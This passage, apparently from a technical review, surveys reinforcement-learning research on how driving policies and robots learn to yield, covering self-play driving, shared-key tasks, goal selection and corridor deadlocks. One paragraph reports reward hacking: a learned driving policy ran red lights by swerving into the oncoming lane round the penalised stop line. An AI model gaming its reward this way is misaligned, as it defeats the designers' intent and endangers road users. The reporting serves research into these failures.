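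The policy also did well among rule-based cars it had never encountered. In 44,097 short scenes based on recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Cars in an earlier self-play study, *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (2020), also learned to yield defensively while merging. The most common cause of their remaining collisions was a sudden stop by the car in front.

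Later projects have kept the basic approach. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) also give each agent random reward weights that it can see. Both then transfer what the policy has learned to a second policy that drives from camera images. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together but gives each type its own rewards and way of moving.

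Self-play does not always improve results. In *DriveZero* (2026), a policy that controlled up to ten other vehicles as well as its own car during training scored about the same as one that controlled only its own car, even with twice as many training updates. Those scores measure driving in general, so they are weak evidence about yielding.

### Which traffic rules emerged in Tartu

The most direct measurements of yielding come from Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They followed Gigaflow's approach on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put the policy in a real car. Their reward terms are similar to Gigaflow's and include penalties for collisions and crossing red lights, but none covers stop signs, right of way or giving way to pedestrians.

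Sisask and colleagues staged several situations on the Tartu map and watched what the policy did. In the stop-line tests, the policy drove two cars, one approaching on the main road and the other on a side road with a stop line, timed to collide if neither changed speed.

| Situation | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn that requires a lane change first | 128 | One turn from the wrong lane |
| Main road meets a side road with a stop line | 63 | No collisions; side-road car yielded in 41%, main-road car in 59% |
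| Pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk | 64 | Car stopped in 39% |
| Pedestrian walking across | 64 | Car stopped in 14%, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and passed in front in 15% |

One of the two cars gave way in every stop-line test, so the policy had learned to yield without any reward for it. But in most cases the wrong car yielded. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines from the policy, the cars crossed in a different order in only one of the 63 tests. The order must have depended on something else, perhaps the cars' speeds or the shape of the junction.

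The crosswalk results fit the idea that the cars learned to yield from the collision penalty. When a pedestrian stayed on the kerb, where there was no danger of a collision, the car usually drove on. Once the pedestrian was walking, the car avoided them in 85% of tests, mostly by passing behind them without stopping. Sisask and colleagues count this as yielding, though a pedestrian might not find it courteous.

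The cars almost always turned from the correct lane, but their timing could be unlike a human driver's. They changed lanes only one to three seconds before left turns.

### Stop signs, red lights and standoffs

Sisask and colleagues also tested the policy in CARLA, a driving simulator with rule-based traffic. They reviewed recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, the car had no other vehicle it needed to interact with. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

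The researchers had deliberately left out a stop-sign penalty because their map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu. A car at a yield sign should stop only if someone is coming. A reward for yielding correctly would be better, but they have not found a general way to detect automatically whether a car has yielded at a line.

Gigaflow had almost no stop-sign violations in the same CARLA tests. This would be easier to explain if its reward did penalise them, as the paper's main text suggests.

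At red lights, the policy exploited a gap in the reward, which is known as reward hacking. The penalty applies when a car crosses a red stop line, but the line spans only the lane that enters the intersection. Some cars moved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and ran the red light without a penalty. This accounted for 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues examined. Most of the others arose because CARLA also counts a violation when a car crosses the line before the light turns red but has not fully entered the intersection when it does. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through the intersection itself on red.

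The CARLA tests also produced mutual yielding. The policy's car sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. The policy's car and the oncoming one both braked in time, but then neither moved. Cars were blocked in 17% of scenarios, either by these standoffs or by tight turns. Two of the policy's 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it did not yield at a four-way stop. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policy relies too heavily on others to cooperate.

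Their training data also show that a careful driver can do little to prevent a collision with a careless one. The weight on collisions ranged from 0 to 1, and 49% of collisions involved a car with a weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. The other car's weight made little difference.

Some of these failures might disappear with more training. The policy that Sisask and colleagues examined most closely has about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's. It trained on 57 years of simulated driving, while Gigaflow's trained on 9,500. On three sets of CARLA routes, it scored between 17 and 29 out of 100, and Gigaflow's scored between 92 and 99.

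### Private conventions

Copies of one policy may learn to coordinate by a convention that works only among themselves. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal and losing 5 for each collision with another agent. Across 20 separate training runs with the same rewards, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, conventions that both work within a group but are incompatible with each other.

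Gigaflow's reward penalises facing against the lane's direction, which largely determines which side cars drive on, but it does not determine who goes first at a junction. The Tartu cars coordinated without collisions in all 63 stop-line tests, but in 59% of them the car from the side road went first, when a human driver on the main road would expect it to yield.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) warns that pure self-play can produce "effective but alien driving conventions" that are incompatible with people. *SPACeR* (2025) also lists divergence from human behaviour among the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and adds a reward for driving like a model trained on human driving.

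Researchers can look for private conventions using cross-play, which pairs policies from separate training runs. The usual procedure, described in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), is to train several policies from different random starting points, test every pairing, and compare the average score of policies paired with their own copies to that of mixed pairs. A large gap suggests that each run has developed its own convention.

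### NOMAD's tests with unfamiliar partners

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on NOMAD, a method for adapting a driving policy to a new city. NOMAD trains a policy to imitate human drivers in one city, such as Boston, then continues training it through self-play on a map of another, such as Singapore. During self-play, a car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road, with no reward for yielding.

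A further penalty keeps the new policy close to the original one, which imitates human drivers. The penalty is 0.08 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the original ones. On the Singapore map, self-play raised the share of cars that reached their goals from 42% to over 90%.

Wang and colleagues trained five policies for each pair of cities and tested all 25 pairings at several stages of training. The table shows results from the stage where policies had the highest success rate when they were tested with copies of themselves. Realism measures how closely the cars' behaviour matches recorded human driving, from 0 to 1.

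| Cities | Success with own copies | Success with other policies | Realism with own copies | Realism with other policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | 94.3% | 94.3% | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Singapore to Boston | 88.5% | 88.2% | 0.729 | 0.727 |
| Singapore to Pittsburgh | 86.2% | 85.8% | 0.719 | 0.720 |

In each of the 48 stages tested, success rates with familiar and unfamiliar partners differed by at most half a percentage point, so the five policies had evidently not developed incompatible conventions.

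In a second test, the policy drove one car while all the others followed paths recorded from human drivers. Success fell in all three city pairs and realism rose, though Wang and colleagues published these results only as plots. They attribute the lower success to merges and yields that depend on the other driver responding as the policy learned to expect. But the recorded cars could not respond, so a human driver who took a slightly different path from the original one might also find that nobody made room. The drop is therefore not necessarily evidence of a private convention. The adapted policies still did much better than those without self-play in the new city.

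The cross-play result is reassuring about NOMAD, but it is weaker evidence about self-play in general. All five policies started from an imitation of human drivers and stayed close to it, and Wang and colleagues attribute their compatibility to this shared starting point. When they trained policies by self-play from scratch, 99% of cars reached their goals in Singapore, but realism levelled off at 0.65 to 0.70, compared with about 0.76 for NOMAD. The cross-play tests did not include policies trained from scratch, which have more freedom to develop their own conventions.

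The test scenes also gave the cars few occasions to yield. The median Singapore scene had only three vehicles and lasted nine seconds, and typically half of the vehicles were moving at the start. Cars driven by policies with different conventions about who goes first could often reach their goals without meeting. All five policies also came from the same code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* proposes pairing policies from separately written implementations of a method, since policies that share code may be compatible for reasons unrelated to the method.

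Anchoring a policy to human driving may not require much data. Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies with a simple reward for reaching the goal safely and 30 minutes of human demonstrations, 2,500 times less data than comparable imitation methods use. They report that the resulting policies coordinate with recorded human drivers whose data they had not used in training.

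## Learning to leave a shared resource when the favour is invisible

The self-play cars learned to wait because pushing in often caused an immediate collision. Many courtesies give no such immediate feedback. A driver who leaves a parking space for a neighbour may never find out whether the neighbour used it, and the neighbour may not know that anyone left it for them. Malenfant and Richards (2026), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call these favours hidden gifts and test whether agents can learn to give them. The difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which earlier action earned a reward.

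### One key for two doors

Malenfant and Richards named their task after the Manitokan, effigies where Plains Indigenous peoples of North America left goods for later travellers. Two agents share a 4 × 4 grid with two doors and a single key, all in random positions. Each agent sees only the nine cells centred on itself. It can move forward, turn left or right, pick up the key, drop it, or open its door if it holds the key.

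An agent earns 0.5 points for opening its own door. If both doors are open, each agent earns 1 more point and the episode ends. Otherwise it ends after 150 steps.

Once its own door is open, an agent has no use for the key. It loses nothing by dropping the key and may earn the extra point, so even a selfish agent should drop it. An agent that keeps the key must not have learned what dropping it achieves, whereas an agent in a corridor may refuse to yield because yielding slows it down.

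The following episode uses the real rewards with invented timings:

| Step | Event | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Agent 1 picks up the key | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | Agent 1 opens its door | 0.5 | 0 |
| 21 | Agent 1 drops the key | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | Agent 2 picks up the key | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | Agent 2 opens its door | 1 | 1.5 |

Agent 1 receives its last point 39 steps after it drops the key, the action that made the point possible. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the point is still worth 0.68 at the time of the drop, so the delay alone does not make the signal weak. But agent 1 makes 39 other moves in the meantime, and a simple learning method also credits them all with the reward.

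The reward also depends on agent 2, which at first has not learned to use a key. If agent 2 then opens its door 3% of the time, dropping the key is worth only 0.02 points on average. Agent 1 would need to drop the key about 32 times before the random error in its estimate of that average fell to 0.02 points.

Early experience even teaches agents not to drop the key. An agent that picks among the six actions at random drops it about one step in six, usually before reaching its door, and so loses its chance of an easy 0.5 points. Agent 2 cannot help by rewarding the favour, because an agent that finds the key on the floor does not know whether the other has already used it. (On such a small grid, an agent might sometimes see the key appear next to its neighbour, so the gift is not hidden in every episode.)

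### Nine algorithms that did worse than chance

Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning algorithms, all with memory of earlier observations. They trained each one ten times, for 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the task. Agents acting at random opened both doors in only a few per cent of episodes, and agents trained with any of the nine algorithms ended up doing so less often.

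The algorithms failed in different ways. Agents trained with VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN, which learn a value for the whole team and divide it among the agents, stopped dropping the key altogether and either held on to it or avoided it. Agents trained with MAPPO, which uses a shared value estimate during training, learned to open their own doors but then kept the key. So did agents trained with SAF, although SAF lets them exchange learned messages. With IPPO, which trains each agent separately, one agent dropped the key more often whenever the other dropped it less.

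COMA, which estimates how much each agent's action contributed to the team's reward, became unstable. The ninth algorithm was a basic actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action that brings more reward than the critic estimated. Agents trained with this method occasionally dropped the key and opened both doors, but less often than random agents.

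Part of this failure may come from Q-learning rather than from the difficulty of learning courtesy. In a version with one agent, one key and one door, a standard Q-learning agent never got above 50% success, even after an extensive search for better settings. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN build on Q-learning, so they may have struggled with finding and using the key as well as with passing it on. MAPPO and IPPO are a better test of courtesy because they build on PPO, which could solve the single-agent version.

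### What the agents needed to know

Malenfant and Richards first suspected that agents lost track of their own progress. They told each agent whether its door was open and whether it held the key, but the actor-critic method, MAPPO, QMIX and COMA all still did worse than chance.

They then told each agent its own last action. With this addition, the actor-critic agents opened both doors much more often than random agents, while the other three methods still failed. An agent that remembers dropping the key can connect that action with a reward that arrives later, though it still learns nothing about what the other agent did.

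Giving agents more than one of their own past actions did not help further. They performed worse with two or four than with one, and about the same with eight or sixteen as with one. When Malenfant and Richards shuffled the order of the eight actions, success fell almost to zero.

It is unclear why the actor-critic method could use this information when MAPPO could not. PPO limits how much a policy can change in one update, and Malenfant and Richards suggest this may be a handicap when the other agent keeps changing. But the methods also differed in their networks and learning rates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that limit.

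The successful agents also relied on a fixed order of play, with the same agent moving first in every step. Their success rate fell sharply when they alternated who moved first between episodes, and they hardly ever succeeded when the program chose the first mover at random. Malenfant and Richards think the agents could no longer predict which of them would reach the key first, so a fixed order may have broken a tie that the reward left unresolved.

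### Paying an agent to drop the key

A designer who knows that dropping the key is the decisive step can reward it directly. Malenfant and Richards tried this and several other changes to the reward, always with actor-critic agents whose input included their last action.

| Change to the reward | Effect on opening both doors |
|---|---|
| One-off reward for dropping the key after opening the door | Agents learned faster |
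| Penalty for every step of holding the key after opening the door | Agents avoided the key |
| Reward only for opening one's own door | No success |
| Reward only when both doors are open | Much less success |
| Small random rewards added during training | Much less success |

The direct reward helped, but Malenfant and Richards note that the agents still struggled. Only the first drop earns the reward, so an agent cannot collect it repeatedly by picking the key up and dropping it again. Malenfant and Richards did not test the reward on agents that lacked information about their own last action, so the experiment does not show whether a direct reward could replace that information.

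The penalty backfired, probably because an agent incurs it before learning how to avoid it. The paper gives the penalty as 0.5 points per step in one place and 1 point in another. Even at 0.5, an agent that still acts at random holds the key for about five more steps after opening its door. It loses about 2.5 points after gaining 0.5, so it would do better never to touch the key. PRIMAL's blocking penalty was less likely to backfire this way, because the agents also learned from a planner's demonstrations how to move aside.

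Agents needed both parts of the original reward. They learned what the key was for from the reward for opening their own door, and the shared reward gave them a reason to pass it on. PRIMAL found that joint rewards made no noticeable difference, and here too agents learned poorly from a joint reward alone.

Agents had even less reason to share in an earlier study from the same group. In *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards (2025) placed four agents in a 30 × 30 world with a different type of berry in each quarter. Each agent received a reward at the end of the episode that rose steeply with the number of types it had collected. The agents could have exchanged berries at a central meeting place, but they mostly stayed in their own quarters, and over 7,000 episodes they almost stopped dropping berries. The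 task had no shared reward, so an agent that left a berry gained only if others did the same for it.

### Correcting for the other agent's learning

The actor-critic agents' success varied widely between training runs. Malenfant and Richards traced this to an assumption in the standard learning rule. They split an agent's expected reward into two parts, where β is the discount factor, r the agent's reward for its own door, r_c the collective reward and T the final step:

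J = E[Σ βᵗ r] + E[βᵀ r_c]

The standard rule, known as the policy gradient, treats rewards as fixed features of the environment. This works for an agent's own door. But once agent 1 has opened its door, the collective reward depends on whether agent 2 uses the key, and agent 2 is still learning. Malenfant and Richards therefore add a term for how the collective reward changes, ∇r_c, which they estimate as follows:

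1. Multiply the collective reward by log π₂, the logarithm of the probability that agent 2's policy gave to its final action.
2. Take the gradient of the expected product with respect to agent 1's parameters. Treating the two policies as independent, this equals E[log π₂] × E[∇r_c].
3. Divide by E[log π₂] to obtain an estimate of ∇r_c, and add it to agent 1's usual update.

This calculation requires agent 2's policy, which an agent that cannot communicate does not have. In a second version, called self-correction, each agent uses its own policy instead. Malenfant and Richards justify this by arguing that the agents share the collective reward and have the same optimal policy.

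The derivation does not fully support self-correction. Step 2 relies on agent 2's probabilities not depending on agent 1's parameters, and this condition fails for self-correction because an agent's probabilities depend on its own parameters. The division can also magnify the term. With two possible actions, it multiplies the gradient by about 1.4 if the agent picks each half of the time and by about 18 if it picks one 99% of the time. However, the gradient itself usually shrinks as a policy becomes more certain. The case for self-correction therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

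In runs of 26,000 episodes, all the actor-critic agents that knew their last action reached fairly high success rates. These rates varied most between runs for the ordinary agents, somewhat less for those with the full correction, and least for those with self-correction. Malenfant and Richards plotted these results without stating the values. Even when only one of the two agents used self-correction, the results varied less, but the pair learned more slowly and succeeded less often than when both used it.

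Agents trained with LOLA, an older method in which an agent anticipates how its partner will learn, eventually succeeded about as often as self-correcting agents, but their performance was less stable. Unlike LOLA, self-correction requires the division of the reward into individual and collective parts to be known in advance.

When Malenfant and Richards reversed the sign of the self-correction term, agents competed for the key and avoided dropping it. This suggests that the term encourages agents to share as well as making their learning steadier. All these results come from two agents on one small grid, and with more agents the collective reward would arrive even later.

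### Leaving the nearer goal to someone else

A designer can avoid this credit problem by giving agents a rule that makes yielding benefit the agent that does it. Uwano and Takadama (2021) did this in *Directionality Reinforcement Learning to Operate Multi-Agent System without Communication*, using mazes where each agent needs its own goal. Each agent observes only its own position. The first agent to reach a goal gets 10 points and later ones get nothing, and an agent that reaches any goal has to stay there.

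Agents that simply maximise this reward tend to head for the nearest goal, even if another agent gets there first. Under Uwano and Takadama's rule, each agent instead learns to reach "the farthest goal among reachable ones". A goal counts as reachable if the agent's average reward there is above 5, meaning that it arrives first more than half of the time. The agent keeps a value for each goal and updates it after an attempt:

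new value = ((n − 1)/n) × old value + t/n

Here n is the number of updates and t is the fewest steps the agent has needed to reach that goal. If the goal is unreachable, zero replaces t/n. A goal's value therefore approaches its distance if it is reachable and zero if it is not. The agent usually aims for the goal with the highest value and occasionally tries another at random.

Suppose two agents are these distances from two goals:

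| Agent | Steps to goal X | Steps to goal Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 4 |

Both would normally choose X. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, X is worth 7.3 points to A at the start and Y only 5.3. To make A aim for Y, the program replaces the 10 points there with an internal reward:

internal reward for Y = 10 × 0.9^(3 − 6) + 10 = 23.7

After discounting, Y is now worth 12.6 points to A, so A heads there. B also heads to Y and arrives first. A stops earning anything at Y, so its value for Y falls and it turns to X. Both agents finish within four steps, whereas they would need six if B took X and A took Y.

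B leaves the nearer goal, X, to A. A never finds out, but it doesn't need to, because it learns for itself that reaching X earns a reward. B earns its own reward as soon as it reaches Y, whereas the agent that drops the key has to wait for the other agent to act.

Uwano (2020) proves in the doctoral thesis *静的・動的環境における通信なしマルチエージェント強化学習の協調行動を導く合理的目的設定* that an earlier version of this rule finds the fastest arrangement for two agents and two goals. The proof assumes unlimited training, no collisions, and a different number of steps for each journey. In one test maze where an agent was equally far from both goals, the pair typically took seven steps when five were possible.

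### The difficulty with five agents

Uwano and Takadama tested the newer rule in ten mazes with two agents and ten with five, training the agents ten times in each maze. They compared it with Profit Sharing, which rewards all the agents when they reach different goals and so uses information about the whole group. The table shows the fewest steps in any of the ten runs, and a value of 100 means every run failed.

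| Maze | Two agents: farthest goal | Two agents: Profit Sharing | Five agents: farthest goal | Five agents: Profit Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 100 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 100 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 13 | 100 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 100 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 100 |
| 8 | 7 | 100 | 7 | 100 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 16 | 100 |

With two agents, the farthest-goal rule and Profit Sharing tied in eight mazes, and the farthest-goal rule did better in two. With five agents, the farthest-goal rule succeeded at least once in every maze, while Profit Sharing never did.

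However, the best result from ten runs is weak evidence of reliability. Uwano's thesis reports the same ten best results for the earlier rule with five agents, but it also gives the medians, which are 100 in every maze, so at least six of the ten runs in each maze must have failed. Uwano and Takadama give no medians for the newer rule, so it may be just as unreliable.

Two agents can divide two goals in two ways, but five agents can divide five goals in 120 ways. If one agent switches goals, it may displace another, which then displaces a third. Uwano and Takadama conclude that in larger groups, agents should prioritize avoiding goals that others reach first over aiming for the farthest goal.

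Agents could also wait for a conflict before yielding. Uwano and Takadama (2017) found in *Comparison Between Reinforcement Learning Methods with Different Goal Selections in Multi-Agent Cooperation* that this required less training, but that aiming for the farthest goal from the start was more reliable. In a later method, presented in *Implicit Cooperative Learning on Distribution of Received Reward in Multi-Agent System* (Uwano, 2023), each agent estimates the others' influence from its own rewards alone, but the reported results again cover only two agents.

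The agents in the 2021 mazes learn to leave each other a goal, but they never have to make room on the way because they can all occupy the same cell. The thesis considers a narrow corridor in which one agent has to pull into a side bay, and concludes that the method would not work there without communication, because the right move depends on where the other agent is and each agent observes only its own position. Uwano suggests adding the agent's previous position to its observations and letting it wait, but does not test this in the corridor.

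## Doorways and corridors where learned avoidance stalls

Robots have trouble in tight passages even when they can observe their neighbours, which Uwano's agents cannot. In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation*, published in November 2025, Wang, Luo and colleagues tested a learned collision-avoidance policy in a doorway and a corridor, and most runs failed.

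Chandra and colleagues use the term "social mini-game" to distinguish encounters in doorways and corridors from those in open space. In a social mini-game, for some period, every route that one agent would prefer conflicts with every route that the other would prefer. In an open hall, one of the two usually has another good route. At a doorway neither does, so at least one must do something it would not otherwise have chosen.

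### A policy with no politeness term

Each of the robots follows waypoints along a precomputed route, and the learned policy adjusts its velocity ten times a second. The reward that Wang, Luo and colleagues used in training has four parts, each with its own positive weight:

reward = w₁ × progress − w₂ × avoidance breach − w₃ × urgency − w₄ × collision

Progress is how many metres closer to its goal the robot gets in one step. The avoidance breach measures how far the robot's velocity lies outside limits like ORCA's half-planes. Urgency is high when the robot is about to hit a neighbour. The last part is a fixed penalty for a collision. No part of the formula depends on whether another robot gets through.

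Two robots that have stopped face to face score zero on all four parts of the reward. If one pushes forward, it incurs the avoidance penalties. Backing up loses progress, so every step of the retreat scores worse than standing still, even though the robot would regain that progress on the way back through.

In the tests, robots started on both sides and had to swap places. A run counted as a success only if every robot arrived within 100 seconds and none collided.

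| Setting | Robots | Learned policy alone | With deadlock detector and planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 4 | 15.63% | 100% |
| Doorway | 6 | 47.95% | 98.44% |
| Doorway | 8 | 39.34% | 95.45% |
| Corridor | 4 | 8.82% | 100% |
| Corridor | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Corridor | 8 | 0% | 100% |

Wang, Luo and colleagues state that they ran each setting 100 times, which would give whole percentages, but the success rates reported for the policy alone are fractional. These rates fit smaller totals, such as 5 successes in 32 runs, 35 in 73, 24 in 61 and 3 in 34. Some runs may be missing from the results, although the paper mentions none. Even if every missing run had been a success, the policy alone would have reached at most 73% in any of those four settings, so it clearly has a problem.

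The jump from 16% with four robots to 48% with six is also odd, since more robots should make a doorway harder to get through. The robots' starting positions were fixed and symmetric, so each setting repeats a single arrangement. The jump may reflect those arrangements more than the number of robots.

Wang, Luo and colleagues call the corridor single-lane, but they give its width as 1.5 metres and each robot's radius as 0.2 metres, which would let two robots pass with 0.7 metres to spare. If those dimensions are right, no robot needed to back out, and a shared passing rule like the one in SA-CADRL might have prevented many of the stalls.

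The test did not include a version of the policy with a politeness term, so it cannot show that adding one would have helped. The best evidence that politeness helps is still ALAN's Deadlock corridor, where removing it clearly slowed the agents.

### Detecting a standstill and re-ordering the robots

Wang, Luo and colleagues left the policy as it was and added a program that watches for deadlocks. It steps in if any of these conditions holds for a robot:

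- **Slow together:** the robot and at least one neighbour have both been slow for several steps, and the neighbour is not getting closer to its next waypoint.
- **Stuck:** the robot has not reached its next waypoint within a time limit.
- **Close pair:** the robot and a neighbour are each other's most imminent collision, and they are about to collide or pass very close.

The close-pair condition can apply before any robot has stopped, so the program may also take over in encounters that the robots would have managed by themselves. The paper does not report how often each condition applied or how long the program controlled the robots.

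Once the detector has found a deadlock, a planner works out how to rearrange the robots:

1. It selects the robot that triggered the detector and its neighbours within 5 metres.
2. It lays a grid over the area around them. Each robot's present cell is its start, and the cell nearest its next waypoint is its goal.
3. It runs an algorithm called Push and Rotate, which takes one robot at a time along the shortest path to its goal. If another robot is in the way, the algorithm pushes it into an empty cell, swaps the two, or moves all the robots on a loop round by one cell.
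4. It turns the result into a list of closely spaced waypoints for each robot.
5. The robots follow these waypoints using the same learned policy, then return to their original routes.

When two robots meet face to face in a narrow corridor, the planner might send one back to the entrance, bring the other out past it, and then send the first one through. The policy does not have to learn anything new for this, because it already steers towards the next waypoint. Placing that waypoint behind the robot removes the local minimum, since backing up then counts as progress.

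Push and Rotate finds a solution whenever one exists, provided that each connected part of the grid has at least two empty cells. Wang, Luo and colleagues use this to prove that their whole system clears any solvable deadlock under the same condition, but their proof also assumes that the learned policy reaches every waypoint it receives. The system's failures in the doorway with six and eight robots show that this guarantee does not always hold in practice.

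The remedy also takes away much of the robots' independence, which makes it closer to temporary central control than to learned courtesy. The planner needs the position and next waypoint of every robot in the group, and the robots have to carry out its plan in step with one another. Wang, Luo and colleagues assume that robots within 5 metres can communicate. Their corridor is 5 metres long, so the group could easily include most of the robots in the corridor, although elsewhere they describe a smaller group.

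### Training robots in tight layouts

The policy may have stalled partly because the layouts were unfamiliar. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, trained robots directly in grid layouts where deadlocks are likely. The rewards in this doctoral thesis are simple:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching one's own goal for the first time | +0.5 |
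| All robots on their goals at once | +1 for each robot |
| Being involved in a collision | −1 |

Robots get no reward for giving way, but the shared bonus gives each one a stake in the others' success. The two positive rewards are the same size as in the key-and-door task, where agents rarely learned to pass on the key.

Müller compared three ways of training. In the first, a central controller sees the whole grid and chooses every robot's move. In the second, each robot acts on its own view, but all the robots share one policy, trained on their combined experience. In the third, each robot learns a separate policy from its own experience. In the second and third, a robot sees the 5 × 5 cells around it, knows its own coordinates and goal, and receives no messages.

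Four of the layouts are small puzzles. In the first three, two robots meet in a corridor with a side bay, in a corridor with waiting space only at its ends, or at a gap in a wall. In the fourth, four robots meet at a crossing. With PPO, one of the two learning algorithms in the thesis, robots reliably learned to solve the first three under every form of training. At the crossing, the central controller failed in three of ten training runs, while the robots that acted on their own views succeeded. The other algorithm, IMPALA, was less reliable, especially when each robot learned separately.

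The robots in the corridor with the bay learned what Uwano thought impossible for agents that observe only their own positions. With a shared policy, they took about 12 steps, against a minimum of nine. But they always started from the same two places, so they may have learned only one fixed manoeuvre.

Robots running the same policy can still take different roles here because each knows its own coordinates. The policy can learn that the robot on the left pulls into the bay. The agents in the two-agent yielding game had no such difference to use.

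Unlike an agent that keeps the key, a robot that refuses to yield cannot reach its own goal. Yielding therefore benefits the robot even without the shared bonus. Müller did not train robots without that bonus, so its contribution is unknown.

The larger layouts represent warehouses and a factory. In each layout, Müller tested four robots on 100 random sets of starts and goals, using shared policies with some memory of earlier observations. For comparison, two classical planners, a multi-robot version of A* and conflict-based search, had one minute to solve each problem. Conflict-based search plans each route separately and then resolves the collisions between them.

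| Layout | A* for several robots | Conflict-based search | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse with parallel aisles | 100% | 83% | 96% | 90% |
| Same warehouse with dead ends | 23% | 33% | 100% | 88% |
| Warehouse with diagonal aisles | 44% | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Factory with one- and two-lane roads | 34% | 77% | 97% | 93% |

The learned policies had their largest advantage in the warehouse with dead ends, where robots have the least room to get round each other. The planners' low scores are weaker evidence about planning in general. Conflict-based search finds the best solution given enough time, so a faster program or a longer limit would probably have raised its score. The time limit also excludes the hours the policies spent in training.

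Central control did badly in these larger layouts because it had to choose among too many joint moves. Four robots with five moves each have 625 joint moves, and the central controller never learned a useful policy in the first warehouse within the training time. The shared policy learned fastest because every robot's experience improved the same network.

### Larger groups and unfamiliar layouts

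The shared policies trained with four robots also worked with more robots. In the warehouse with parallel aisles, PPO's success rate stayed high with up to eight robots, then declined to zero by 18.

Policies did worse in layouts they had not trained on. A PPO policy trained only in the factory succeeded in 34.3% of problems on average across all four larger layouts, including the factory. When Müller added the warehouse with diagonal aisles to its training, without increasing the number of training steps, the average rose to 57.9%. When the policy trained instead on the factory and three of the small puzzles, the average fell to 9.7%.

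Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so the values could change. Still, robots that practised giving way in small puzzles did not carry the skill over to a warehouse. This makes it more likely that the policy of Wang, Luo and colleagues stalled not only because its reward lacked courtesy but also because it had not trained in such passages.

### Standing still to avoid collisions

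Müller also trained vehicles in a commercial factory simulator, where they carry products along single-lane tracks. A vehicle can drive forwards, reverse or stay still. It earns 1 point for delivering a finished product and 0.1 for each pickup or correct drop-off. It loses 1 point for a collision and 0.01 per step for each idle processing station.

With two vehicles, many training settings produced vehicles that stayed still. Their average reward was about −20, equal to the total penalty for two idle stations over an episode of 1,000 steps. The best settings reached only −16.9. A single collision carries the same penalty as 50 steps with both stations idle, so an unskilled vehicle can earn more reward by not moving.

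The vehicles may also have lacked the information they needed to yield. Müller's formula for a vehicle's observations includes its own position and speed but not those of the other vehicles, although a summary table could mean that it observes theirs too.

Robots in dense crowds can freeze in a similar way when every move seems likely to cause a collision. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a robot among 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in an area of 3 × 3 metres and tested it among up to 21. With 21, it reached its goal without a collision in 86.4% of runs, compared with 74.8% for ORCA, and it was stationary less than 1% of the time. An added reward includes a penalty for getting too close to people, which counts for less per person as the crowd gets denser. Without this added reward, the success rate was 79.6%. What the robot observed had a much larger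 effect. Success fell to 2% when the number of pedestrians it tracked could exceed the number seen in training. The pedestrians follow fixed rules, so they cannot learn to exploit the robot or adapt to it. The results also do not show how much the robot delayed them, and the test area was open, with no doorways.

### Inferring a yielding reward from people

A designer may find it easier to show a robot how to yield than to write a reward for yielding. In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) had human experts demonstrate how a simulated robot should get through a narrow opening while a person comes the other way, then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from the demonstrations. Sun and colleagues used the same approach with recorded lane changes.

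Their reward is a map that divides the 6 × 6 metres around the opening into 3,600 cells. A neural network gives each cell a value based on an overhead image of the scene, the recent paths of the robot and the person, the person's speed and direction, and the robot's goal. During training, the program compares the path that the current map would produce with the expert's path, and adjusts the values to bring the two closer.

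The program looks ahead ten grid steps, so a path on the grid seems to keep moving even if the expert stopped. Kathuria and colleagues therefore added stops to the training paths wherever experts had paused for at least three seconds. They had only 15 demonstrations, so they also generated extra paths from nearby starting points. The extra paths created isolated high and low values on the map where a robot could get stuck, and a further training term smoothed these out.

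The trained robot recalculates the map and its path every 0.2 seconds, and ORCA steers it along that path. As the person approaches, the robot moves to a place that leaves them room, waits there until they have passed, and then sets off for its goal.

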